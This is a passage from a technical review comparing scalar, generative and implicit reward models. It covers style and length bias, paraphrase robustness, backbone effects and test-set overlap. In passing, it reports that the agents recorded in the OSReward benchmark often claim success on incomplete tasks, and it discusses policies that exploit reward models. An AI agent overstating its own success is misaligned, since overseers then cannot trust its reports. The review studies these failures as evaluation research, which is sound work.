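Ordinary training encourages this reliance. Suppose annotators preferred the longer answer in 70% of training pairs. A scalar model that could detect only length would minimise its loss by giving the longer answer an extra reward of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, because $\sigma(0.85) \approx 0.7$. A real model also detects content, but it keeps part of this bonus as long as length helps predict the labels. On a test pair where the longer answer is wrong, the correct answer scores higher only if its better content adds more reward than the length bonus.

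Formatting and stock phrases can work in the same way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* presents this as a weakness of Bradley-Terry training, because if most winning answers are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness even for prompts where they don't matter. But an A/B judge has the same loss, so it also benefits from any cue that predicts the label. If generative judges are less affected by such cues, the reason must be something other than the loss, perhaps the instructions they receive or a rationale that checks the content.

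Some cues reflect what the annotators were told to value. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a large set of human comparisons in which annotators were instructed to judge code on comments and style as well as correctness. A model trained on those labels should prefer well-commented code, but that preference is misleading on a test that only checks whether the program works.

### The same answers in other words

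Razin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase both answers in each of their 200 UltraFeedback test pairs, with as little overlap in wording as possible, and also translate them into French and Spanish. The table gives the average accuracy of the reward models they trained on UltraFeedback.

| Test answers | Scalar model | Drop | Verdict-token judge | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.2% | | 71.4% | |
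| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 6.5 points | 66.7% | 4.7 points |
| French | 64.5% | 10.7 points | 66.0% | 5.4 points |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 9.0 points | 67.2% | 4.2 points |

Rewording the answers lowers the scalar model's accuracy by 8.7 points on average and the judge's by 4.8, which leaves both at about 66.5%. The scalar model loses its 3.8-point lead, which suggests that the lead depended on the original wording. This reading is tentative because 3.8 points is only about eight of the 200 underlying comparisons.

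This design improves on most tests of distribution shift because it keeps the prompts and the underlying comparisons the same. The paraphrases were mostly faithful. Razin and colleagues checked 40 by hand and found one that changed the meaning, and GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of all 400. But even a faithful paraphrase can change which answer is better. If one answer won because it was better written, and GPT-4.1 rewrote both equally well, the old label may no longer be right. Some of each drop could come from such labels.

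Training on mathematics gives the opposite result. On the mathematics part of RewardBench, the scalar model loses no accuracy and the judge loses about six points. Razin and colleagues classify this test as a change of wording because the subject stays the same. But the problems and the sources of the solutions also change, and the RewardBench pairs contain formatting cues that could help one model more than the other.

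*reWordBench* (2025) covers a wider range of edits. It applies 28 transformations to RewardBench items, including paraphrases, realistic noise, and changes specific to code, mathematics or safety. Each is meant to preserve the meaning, or at least the ranking of the answers. The top models on RewardBench all proved brittle, and regularisation during training made reward models more consistent. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) ran the same benchmark on Bradley-Terry and pairwise models built from Gemma and Qwen backbones. Its charts compare training methods within each design, so they give little evidence on whether scalar or generative models handle rewording better.

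### Why meaning carries over to new words

Razin and colleagues' update formula for scalar models also shows how training on some words affects the rewards of others. With a frozen backbone, the reward of a new answer changes in proportion to $\langle \mathbf{h},\ \mathbf{h}^+ - \mathbf{h}^- \rangle$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the new answer's hidden state and $\mathbf{h}^+$ and $\mathbf{h}^-$ are those of the winner and loser in training. The new answer's words affect this change only through $\mathbf{h}$. Suppose the winner "yes" has the hidden state (1, 0) and the loser "no" has (0, 1). If pretraining has placed "certainly" near "yes", at (0.9, 0.2), the inner product is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so its reward rises even though the word never appeared in the reward model's training data. For "nope", at (0.1, 0.8), the inner product is −0.7 and the reward falls. The same mechanism applies to the Yes/No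 judge.

Implicit reward models, the by-product of direct preference optimization, work differently. Their reward is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which depends on the probability of each token in the answer. In the formula for one training step, every token $a$ of the new answer forms a pair with every token $b$ of the winner. Each pair contributes the inner product of the hidden states from which the model predicts $a$ and $b$, multiplied by

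$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - p(a) - q(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v).$$

Here $p$ is the next-token distribution at $b$'s position in the winner, $q$ is the distribution at $a$'s position in the new answer, and the first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The loser's tokens contribute the same way, but with the opposite sign.

Suppose both distributions give "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and some third token 0.1, so that the sum is 0.42. If both tokens are "yes", $\rho = 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42$. If the winner contains "yes" and the new answer contains "certainly", $\rho = -0.4 - 0.5 + 0.42 = -0.48$. A training step that raises the reward of "yes" can lower that of "certainly", even when their hidden states are closely aligned, because making one word more likely leaves less probability for the other in the same position. For the same reason, training against "no"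 can raise the reward of "nope".

Razin and colleagues confirmed this in a small controlled test. The prompts asked whether a model agreed with a statement. In training, the winning answers agreed, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and the losing ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". The reworded test answers included "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Scalar models and verdict-token judges ranked every reworded pair correctly. Implicit models were perfect on the original wording but scored about 2% on the rewordings. Guessing would score 50%, so they almost always preferred the losing answer when the wording was new.

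A theorem in the paper covers a simpler case, with a frozen backbone and one-token answers. Training an implicit model then changes only the rows of the unembedding matrix that belong to tokens in the training answers. The raw scores of all other tokens stay the same, so training gives the model no basis for ranking one unseen token above another, and its accuracy on them stays at 50%. A scalar model can rank unseen tokens correctly if the backbone arranges their hidden states by meaning.

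The failure is much milder on realistic chat answers. After UltraFeedback training, the implicit model scores 64.6% on the original answers, 57.9% on the paraphrases, and 61.6% and 61.2% on the French and Spanish translations. Its average drop of 4.4 points is about half the scalar model's, but it is less accurate than the scalar model on all four versions. The mathematics results are closer to those of the controlled test. The implicit model falls from 97.2% on RewardMATH to 51.5% on RewardBench mathematics.

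Liu and colleagues report a counterexample from their benchmark, RM-Bench. Implicit models scored 2.0 to 5.3 points higher than scalar models trained on the same four preference datasets. Without the reference model in the reward formula, the implicit models scored below the scalar models on every dataset. The two papers do not necessarily conflict, because RM-Bench also changes the subject matter, and Razin and colleagues' implicit models did well under domain shift.

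The scalar model's hidden states can encode length and formatting as well as meaning. If preferred answers are usually longer than rejected ones, $\mathbf{h}^+ - \mathbf{h}^-$ will on average point partly in the direction of length, and training will raise the reward of other long answers regardless of content.

### Style against substance

RM-Bench measures this by crossing three styles of correct answer with three styles of wrong answer.

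| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Liu and colleagues give the rewards from one scalar model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, for the question about Schrödinger's cat. The short correct answer gets 4.48 and the short wrong answer, which differs by one word, gets 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer, with an added clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, gets 4.66. The model passes the Normal comparison by 0.01 and fails the Hard one by 0.18. The added clause raises the wrong answer's reward by 0.19, which is 19 times the difference between the two short answers.

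In 2024, the scalar model with the best overall score on RM-Bench was Skywork-Reward, an 8B model. It scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its Hard score in mathematics was 28.4%, so it usually chose the wrong solution when that solution had the more elaborate style.

*RLBFF* provides newer scores, including a fairly closely matched comparison between a scalar model and a reasoning judge (the first two rows of the table), which were both trained on the same prompts and answers from HelpSteer3. The last column roughly measures style preference, since a reward model that ignored style would score about the same on Easy and Hard.

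| Reward model | Backbone | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Llama-3.3-70B | 89.2% | 82.0% | 64.2% | 25.0 points |
| Reasoning judge | Nemotron-Super-49B | 91.2% | 85.7% | 71.2% | 20.0 points |
| Verdict-token judge, one principle | Llama-3.3-70B | 85.3% | 82.3% | 72.2% | 13.1 points |
| Verdict-token judge, many principles | Llama-3.3-70B | 85.5% | 84.9% | 80.5% | 5.0 points |
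| Reasoning judge, many principles | Qwen3-32B | 88.9% | 86.4% | 83.4% | 5.5 points |

The first reasoning judge leads the scalar model by 7.0 points on Hard and by 3.7 points on Normal, where the styles match. Only about half of its lead on Hard therefore suggests that it is less affected by style.

The judge and the scalar model have related but different backbones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that its developers first tried, without success, to build the judge from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the scalar model's backbone. They then switched to a related model already trained to reason, and that earlier training may account for some of the judge's lead.

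*HelpSteer3-Preference* also gives the same scalar model a Hard score of 71.9%, which would erase the judge's lead, but that figure doesn't fit the rest of its row. Each split covers three of the nine comparisons, so the overall score should be the average of the three splits. The splits listed there average 81.9%, but the overall score is 78.5%, which is the average of the splits in *RLBFF*.

The principle-trained judges learned from different labels than the scalar model. *RLBFF* extracts yes-or-no judgments on principles such as clarity and accuracy from annotators' written feedback. The one-principle judge learned to judge only whether an answer was helpful, while the others learned to apply whichever principle appeared in the prompt. In the test, each category's prompt used the principle that suited it best.

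Training on many principles has a larger effect than reasoning. It raises the verdict-token judge's score on Hard from 72.2% to 80.5%. The reasoning judge scores 2.9 points higher still, but it uses a different backbone. The verdict token may contribute little. Testing a scalar head trained on the same labels, with the principle in its input, would show whether the verdict-token format matters.

Preference data can have a similarly large effect on scalar models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* compares two such models built from the same backbone, one trained on English comparisons and the other on multilingual ones. When both answers are short, the English model scores 84.6% and the multilingual model 84.7%. When the wrong answer becomes detailed and the correct one stays short, the English model falls to 59.8% and the multilingual model only to 78.3%. Averaged over the three Hard comparisons, they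 score 63.5% and 78.3%, a gap of nearly 15 points, which is twice the gap between the scalar model and the reasoning judge.

The gap between unrelated scalar models and reasoning judges depends on which models are compared. *Think Twice* (2025) lists a 70B scalar model at 70.9% on RM-Bench overall and two smaller reasoning judges at 83.9% and 85.9%, but the multilingual scalar model reaches 82.4%.

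### Longer rationales on the same backbone

*Think-RM* (2025) has a better-matched comparison, though without separate Hard scores. Every model started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and was trained on the same 6,000 or so pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier set of human comparisons. Some judges learned from short rationales written by either people or QwQ-32B, while others learned from QwQ-32B's much longer internal reasoning.

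| Reward model | Tokens per judgment on RM-Bench | HelpSteer2 (in-distribution) | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | none | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Judge, short human rationales | 102 | 81.0% | 67.8% |
| Judge, short QwQ-32B rationales | 401 | 76.1% | 67.5% |
| Judge, long QwQ-32B reasoning | 3,229 | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 1,799 | 81.5% | 75.1% |

The long-reasoning judge without reinforcement learning is slightly less accurate than the scalar model in distribution but 6.9 points more accurate on RM-Bench, which fits the pattern of effective robustness. The judge trained on human rationales leads the scalar model by 5.4 points in distribution, but that lead disappears on RM-Bench, so a short rationale evidently isn't enough for effective robustness here.

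Two alternative explanations from earlier experiments are less plausible here. The judges trained on short and long QwQ-32B texts had the same teacher, although the long texts contain far more of its reasoning. Voting over 16 short judgments per comparison uses more than 6,000 tokens but raises the score only from 67.5% to 68.6%, which doesn't close the gap.

It is harder to tell whether the long-reasoning judges resist style or just solve more problems. After reinforcement learning, the judge leads the scalar model by 12.8 points in mathematics, 5.3 in chat, 3.2 in safety and 0.8 in code. Mathematics accounts for about three-quarters of the overall lead, partly because *Think-RM* weights each domain by its number of prompts. The official RM-Bench scoring, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) follows in its study of bias in reward models, weights the four domains equally. With equal weights,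 the lead shrinks from 6.8 to 5.5 points.

### When style is part of quality

A reward model should ignore style only when style is irrelevant. *RLBFF* also introduces PrincipleBench, a set of 487 comparisons on qualities such as clarity, relevance, and freedom from repetition. On this benchmark, the scalar model scores 89.5%, and the reasoning judge trained on the same prompts and answers scores 82.1%.

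Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because a pairwise judge has to be right in both answer orders. But the principle-trained reasoning judge reads one answer at a time and still scores only 83.8%, compared with 91.6% for its verdict-token counterpart. *RLBFF* suggests that backbones trained on mathematics and code make reasoning judges focus too much on correctness. PrincipleBench comes from the validation part of HelpSteer3, so this is an in-distribution weakness, not a failure to transfer.

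### Answer order and the judging prompt

Generative judges' verdicts can depend on the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions, and some judges accept answers with no content.

*RLBFF* measured the effect of order on RewardAnything, an 8B reasoning judge that compares answers side by side. On JudgeBench, it was right 77.1% of the time when the correct answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. It was right in both orders on 62.6% of pairs. By subtraction, its verdict depended on the order in 17% of pairs, favouring the first answer in 14.5% and the second in 2.5%.

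Whether this judge beats the scalar model trained on HelpSteer3 depends on the scoring rule. The scalar model scores 68.9%, while the judge scores 62.6% under JudgeBench's strict rule and 71.1% when its results are averaged over the two answer orders. Pointwise judges avoid this sensitivity to answer order because they score each answer separately.

Generative reward models are still sensitive to the judging prompt. The many-principle verdict-token judge scored 76.3% on JudgeBench when its prompt named a principle suited to each category, but 70.9% when the prompt always named "accuracy of information". On RM-Bench, the score fell less, from 83.6% to 81.9%. Choosing a principle for each test category is a form of tuning that an ordinary scalar model can't benefit from. With the fixed principle, the judge's lead over the scalar model on JudgeBench shrinks from 7.4 points to 2.0.

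## Backbone size and pretraining knowledge

A generative judge may do well on an unfamiliar subject because its format generalizes, or because its backbone could already judge such answers before preference training. Generative and scalar models may differ mainly in how much of that ability they keep after preference training. Training a scalar model's new head can disrupt the hidden states that encode the backbone's knowledge, whereas a generative judge keeps its pretrained output layer.

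The gradient of the loss shows how this could happen. One training step pushes the winner's hidden state in the direction $g\,\mathbf{u}$ and the loser's in the direction $-g\,\mathbf{u}$, where $g$ is again the probability the scalar model gives to the wrong ranking. The head $\mathbf{u}$ starts with random weights, so the direction of the earliest pushes is unrelated to what the backbone has learned. For an A/B judge, the corresponding direction is $\mathbf{u}_A - \mathbf{u}_B$, which the language model already uses to choose between the two letters.

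Suppose one entry of the hidden state encodes accuracy and another encodes formality, and the randomly initialized head happens to weight formality more. Early training then makes the backbone represent winning answers as more formal, and the head comes to depend on that signal, which may be missing on other subjects.

If this explanation is right, judges with no preference training should do well on unfamiliar data, and scalar models should improve when training preserves the backbone's hidden states.

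### Judges without preference training

Mahan and colleagues' untrained 8B judge came within five points of its best trained version on RewardBench. Stronger backbones do better. Wang and colleagues report that, with only a prompt, GPT-4 scores 86.0% on RewardBench and GPT-4o scores 84.6%. Both beat the trained 8B verdict-token judge, which scores 80.0%. But GPT-3.5-turbo scores only 64.5%, so an untrained judge's performance depends on its backbone.

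Two benchmarks allow a more informative comparison, between trained and untrained judges with the same backbone. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 existing reward models on more than 18,000 pairs of answers to real users' prompts. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating computers and phones. The judge sees screenshots and a text log and decides whether the agent completed its task. The table gives accuracy on RMB's helpfulness pairs and on the full OSReward set.

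| Test | Backbone | Untrained judge | Trained judge | Scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMB | Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 72.5% | 78.1% |
| RMB | Llama-3.1-70B | 81.1% | 75.3% | |
| OSReward | Qwen3.5-9B | 76.7% | 86.1% | |
| OSReward | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 82.2% | 85.6% | |

Training helps the smaller backbones more. On OSReward, it adds 9.4 points to the 9B judge and 3.4 to the 35B. These judges were trained on recordings similar to the benchmark's, so the gains are close to in-distribution. On RMB, training raises the 8B judge's score by 5.0 points but lowers the 70B judge's by 5.8, which is consistent with training overwriting some of the larger backbone's ability.

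The 8B scalar model is harder to reconcile with this explanation because it has a new head and still beats the trained judge by 5.6 points. Both models come from Skywork but may have had different training data, so the gap is weak evidence about format. RMB's harmlessness results would be a useful check, but each of the two trained judges has the same score there on pairs as on the harder best-of-n test, which suggests a copying error.

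### Scalar models that keep the language-modelling head

A more direct test is to protect the hidden states while training a scalar model. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, did this by keeping the language-modelling head next to the new reward head. Both heads use the same hidden states, and training minimises a weighted sum of their losses:

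$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w \mid x)\big).$$

The reward loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The text loss trains the language-modelling head to give the winning answer a high probability. With the default values $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, an answer with a log-probability of −100 adds about 0.1 to the total loss, while the reward loss starts near 0.69. At test time the model outputs a single number, like any other scalar model.

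Yang and colleagues trained their model on Unified-Feedback, the dataset that GRAM's developers later used. They compared their model with an ordinary scalar model and with one whose backbone was frozen, so only the head was trained. MT-Bench consists of human choices between chatbot answers.

| Training pairs | Scalar model | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
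| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | With text loss | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
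| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 400,000 pairs, adding the text loss raises accuracy by 1.1 points in distribution, 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. The gains are larger on unfamiliar data, even though the model still expresses its judgment in the same way.

The frozen models provide weaker evidence that a new head damages the backbone. With 8,000 pairs, freezing the backbone beats ordinary training by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment but makes no difference on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs or more, ordinary training is better on both. Training on these larger datasets could still damage the backbone, because the comparison measures only the net effect of what training adds and removes. But the result suggests that a random head alone is unlikely to explain a gap between formats after 400,000 pairs.

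A version with the same linear head as the baseline differs from it only in the added text loss. With 400,000 training pairs, the text loss raises RewardBench accuracy from 68.2% to 71.5% for a 2B backbone and from 76.3% to 79.5% for a 7B backbone. With 40,000 pairs, the 7B model gains 10.1 points, about six of them from the Reasoning section. But Reasoning scores range from 43.6% to 82.5% among the 7B models trained on those pairs, so some of that gain may be due to chance.

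The benefit may not come entirely from preserved knowledge. Averaging three ordinary scalar models, which does nothing to preserve that knowledge, gives 76.8% on HHH-Alignment and 73.7% on MT-Bench with 400,000 pairs. The gain from averaging is about half the gain from the text loss on HHH-Alignment and slightly larger on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, though, the text loss scores higher than averaging by 6.5 points on HHH-Alignment and 1.9 on MT-Bench.

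Label smoothing, which GRAM's comparison applied only to judges, has no consistent effect here. With 400,000 pairs, it changes the RewardBench score by +2.4 points for the 2B backbone and 0 for the 7B. With 40,000 pairs, the changes are −3.4 for the 2B and +3.9 for the 7B. The smoothed loss printed in the paper is the ordinary loss multiplied by 0.8. This is probably a misprint, but if the code uses the printed formula, these changes are mostly noise between runs.

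Yang and colleagues also derive the text loss from a different idea, training the reward model against a policy that tries to exploit it:

$$\min_\theta\ \Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\theta) + \gamma \max_\pi \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_\theta] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}.$$

The second term is large when some policy can earn high rewards without moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best such policy, $\pi^*$, gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$. If the rewards of the winning answers average zero, the maximum equals

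$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi^*(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is fixed, minimising this makes the winning answers more probable under $\pi^*$. Training therefore discourages high rewards for answers that never win in the preference data.

Computing $\pi^*$ requires a sum over every possible answer, so Yang and colleagues replace it with the language-modelling head. This breaks the exact link between the reward and the policy, so it is unclear why the method works. One of their experiments tests a simpler regulariser that raises the rewards of winning answers without using a language-modelling head. With 400,000 pairs and the 2B backbone, it adds 1.6 points each on HHH-Alignment and RewardBench but loses 0.5 on MT-Bench. The language-modelling head therefore seems to account for most of the method's benefit, although the simpler regulariser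 is a cruder approximation of the objective.

In Wang and colleagues' replication, adding the text loss improved the scalar model with the 8B backbone but not with the 3B backbone. With the 8B backbone, it raised RewardBench accuracy from 74.1% to 77.4%, closing more than half of the gap with the verdict-token judge, and HHH-Alignment accuracy from 76.0% to 79.7%, almost level with the judge's 80.3%. With the 3B backbone, the scalar model's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 71.2% on RewardBench and from 76.1% to 72.4% on HHH-Alignment when the text loss was added.

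The 3B model also lost 2.7 points in distribution, which suggests a badly tuned run more than a failure of transfer. The method is sensitive to the weight $\alpha$. Yang and colleagues found that 0.001 worked better for a linear head than their default of 0.01, and that 0.1 was too high. Even so, the method helps one Llama model and hurts another, so these results can't show that lost knowledge explains the whole gap.

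### Learning to write answers before judging them

GRAM also trains the backbone on text generation, but before preference training and with a generative judge. In the first stage, the model reads a prompt $x$ and learns to write both answers from a comparison, without being told which one won:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\log\pi([y_a, y_b] \mid x).$$

Wang and colleagues took these answers from Unified-Feedback and ignored the labels. In the second stage, the model learns to output A or B in the usual way, with label smoothing.

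GRAM's first stage accounts for most of its lead over the plain 8B judge on RewardBench (85.1% against 80.0%), since label smoothing alone added only 0.7 points. In-distribution accuracy also rises, from 66.8% to 70.4%, which means much of the improvement is in general quality, not just transfer.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the subject of the unlabelled text. They first trained three of the models to generate the answers in 100,000 unlabelled pairs. They then trained every model on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries and tested it on summaries.

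| Unlabelled answers | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General, including summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Text without any summaries provides 10.9 points of the total gain of 18.2, so most of the benefit can't come from familiarity with the test subject. The model may be learning how answers relate to prompts, or just adapting to two answers in one sequence. Familiar subject matter still adds as much as 7.3 points, which shows that a reward model's familiarity with a subject missing from the preference data can depend on the text its backbone was trained on.

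GRAM's first stage changes only the language model, so a developer could add a scalar head afterwards, but the comparison doesn't include such a model. Yang and colleagues' text loss is the closest substitute, since it also trains a scalar model's backbone to write answers. In Wang and colleagues' 8B experiments, the text loss added 3.3 points on RewardBench, while GRAM's first stage added roughly four to the judge. Training on writing answers may help scalar and generative reward models by similar amounts.

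### One format on many backbones

Scalar models trained on the same data score differently depending on their backbone, which suggests that fitting a scalar head doesn't erase most of the backbone's knowledge. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained scalar models from 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters, using one small preference dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, and tuning the learning rate for each model. Within groups of similar size, the best backbones scored 3% to 14% higher on RewardBench than the Llama-3 model that developers would usually have chosen.

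The same study also holds backbone size constant and varies only the training after pretraining. Every model in this table started as Llama-3.1-8B. Tulu 3, an openly documented chat model, appears at three successive stages of its training.

| Backbone | RewardBench | Reasoning | Safety | Chat Hard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 72.9% | 79.1% | 64.7% | 53.7% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.2% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 68.2% | 95.3% |
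| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 84.2% | 85.8% | 84.9% | 70.8% | 95.3% |
| Tulu 3, after DPO | 81.6% | 80.1% | 82.3% | 69.1% | 94.7% |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.5% | 83.5% | 65.6% | 93.3% |

The scores span 11.3 points, nearly twice the gap between the two formats in GRAM's 8B comparison. The Safety score rises by about 20 points after supervised fine-tuning. Since the preference data and the head are the same, that ability must have come from the backbone, and fitting a scalar head didn't erase it. The later Tulu stages lower the score, so further training doesn't always make the backbone a better starting point.

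Ahrabian and colleagues could also predict a scalar model's RewardBench score before training it. They used the number of parameters and scores on four benchmarks: two on coding, one on toxic text, and one on following instructions. The average error was 3.2%. Adding estimates of what was in the backbone's pretraining data reduced this to 1.7%, although with ten inputs and only 40 models, some of the improvement could be overfitting.

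Larger preference datasets can also make up for a small backbone. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained scalar models on 26 million comparisons using only the Bradley-Terry loss. The table compares two of these models with generative judges, using results from the paper.

| Reward model | PPE Correctness | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Qwen3-0.6B | 68.3% | 74.5% | 74.4% |
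| Scalar, Qwen3-8B | 75.1% | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.1% | 73.8% | 73.1% |
| RM-R1, 32B reasoning judge | | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| J1, 70B reasoning judge | 72.9% | | 82.7% |

The smallest scalar model beats GPT-4o on all three tests, and the 8B model matches or beats reasoning judges that have four to nine times as many parameters. High accuracy on these benchmarks therefore does not require a generative format.

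It is less clear whether these scalar models transfer better. Their training comparisons come from more than 40 public sources, so the benchmarks probably contain little that is far from the training data. People checked a small part of the data, and a group of strong language models labelled much more, using similar human-labelled comparisons as examples. Some of the scalar models' accuracy may therefore come from the labels of much larger generative models.

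Larger backbones still score higher with this much data, but each doubling in size adds less. The Qwen3 models average 70.9% across seven benchmarks with 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2% with 1.7 billion, 77.8% with 4 billion and 79.3% with 8 billion. The gain per doubling falls from about 2.9 points between the two smallest models to 1.5 between the two largest. An 8B Llama model from the previous Skywork series averages 69.1%, less than the new 0.6B model.

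### What mixed rankings compare

Public rankings usually list models with different backbones, training data and formats together. In RMB, for example, GPT-4o ranks first with an overall score of 73.8% and Qwen2-72B-Instruct second with 72.3%, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that generative models show great promise as reward models. But all four generative models in the top five are either closed commercial systems or have more than 70 billion parameters, while the scalar models have between 7 and 34 billion.

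The only scalar model in the top five has 34 billion parameters and scores 71.2%. An 8B scalar model is sixth with 69.3%, just ahead of the prompted Llama-3.1-70B at 68.9%. The same 8B backbone scores 49.0% when prompted as a judge. Much of the generative models' lead in this ranking therefore comes from which backbones people chose to prompt. RMB's labels are also based on GPT-4's ratings, which may favour GPT-4o. Human annotators agreed with those labels on only 75% to 78% of a sample.

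General ability seems to carry over to judging. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the generative models' RMB scores and their positions in a public ranking of chatbots. Parameter count is a less reliable predictor of judging performance. In the InternLM2 series, the 7B scalar model scores 67.1% on RMB and the 20B model scores 62.9%. On OSReward, Qwen3-VL-8B beats Qwen3-VL-235B by 3.1 points.

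Rankings of scalar models are also weak evidence about scalar models in general, because many of the top entries are so similar. Ahrabian and colleagues found that more than half of RewardBench's top 30 entries in December 2024 used a Llama-3 backbone. Skywork's developers later found that 16 of the benchmark's top 20 shared a backbone or had very similar training data.

The 2026 OSReward ranking covers 27 general-purpose models, all prompted as judges, and no scalar models, so it can't be used to compare the two formats. It does show how much the backbone matters when the format and prompt stay the same, with accuracy ranging from 69.4% for Qwen3-VL-30B to 89.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

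### More thinking on stronger backbones

Sun and colleagues also ran some of the OSReward judges with different amounts of thinking. In all settings, every judge wrote a brief explanation before its verdict, so the results measure what further reasoning adds to that explanation.

| Judge | Change in thinking | Accuracy before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Off to on | 77.1% | 2.8 points |
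| Qwen3.5-397B | Off to on | 85.8% | 0.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Very high to maximum | 87.7% | 0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very high to maximum | 89.5% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium to very high | 89.0% | 1.4 points |

The first four rows indicate that extra thinking helps weak judges and adds almost nothing to the strongest. The same pattern appears in RMB, where asking for step-by-step reasoning greatly improved an 8B judge but made little difference to larger ones. A judge with a strong backbone may reach the right verdict without writing out much reasoning.

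But the comparison isn't quite fair to the stronger judges, because the Qwen models went from no thinking to thinking, while the Claude models were already thinking a great deal. GPT-5.5, which had more room to increase its thinking, gained 1.4 points despite starting at 89.0%. That eliminated about an eighth of its errors, roughly the same proportion as for Qwen3-VL-8B. With 1,019 recordings, this gain amounts to 14 verdicts and the smallest gain in the table to only four, so the decline in gains may be less steep than it looks.

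Strong backbones haven't made judging easy either. On OSReward's 284 hardest recordings, the best untrained judge scores 69.7%, the same as a judge that always answers "fail". Across the full benchmark, most errors occur when judges accept incomplete tasks, often because the agent reports success. All the model families share this tendency, so a developer can't count on a new backbone to remove it.

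If backbones keep improving, prompting one without preference training will become a better option in more domains. Such a judge hasn't been trained on preference data, so the distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution doesn't apply in the usual sense. Preference training would then improve the backbone less and risk damaging it more, as the 70B results on RMB suggest. Scalar models would also gain from better backbones. In GRAM's experiments, the verdict-token judge leads the scalar model on RewardBench by about six points with both the 3B and the 8B backbone. There is no sign yet that the gap depends on size, though 3B to 8B is a narrow range.

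Smaller trained models will stay in use because they cost less to run. Judging the full OSReward set costs about $45 with GPT-5.5 and $1.36 with the trained 9B judge, which is 3.4 points less accurate. Reinforcement learning can require millions of judgments, and at that scale many developers will have to train a small reward model and choose between a generative and a scalar format.

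## Overlap and built-in cues in the test sets

A test set measures transfer only if its contents are new to the reward models being tested. Developers built most public test sets from older benchmarks, and some of the prompts and answers had been public for years, so copies may be in the preference data or the backbone's pretraining text. A test set can also have a built-in cue, a superficial feature that separates right answers from wrong ones, so that a reward model can score very well or very badly without judging the content.

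### What a reward model may have met before

The simplest form of overlap is a test prompt that also appears in the preference data. When generative and scalar models train on the same pairs, this distorts the comparison only if one kind gains more from a familiar prompt. Scalar models might gain more, since Wang and colleagues' scalar models fit their training source more closely than the generative judges did. Overlap would then make the judge's lead on RewardBench look too small. This is a conjecture, because the best-documented case of overlap involves only scalar models.

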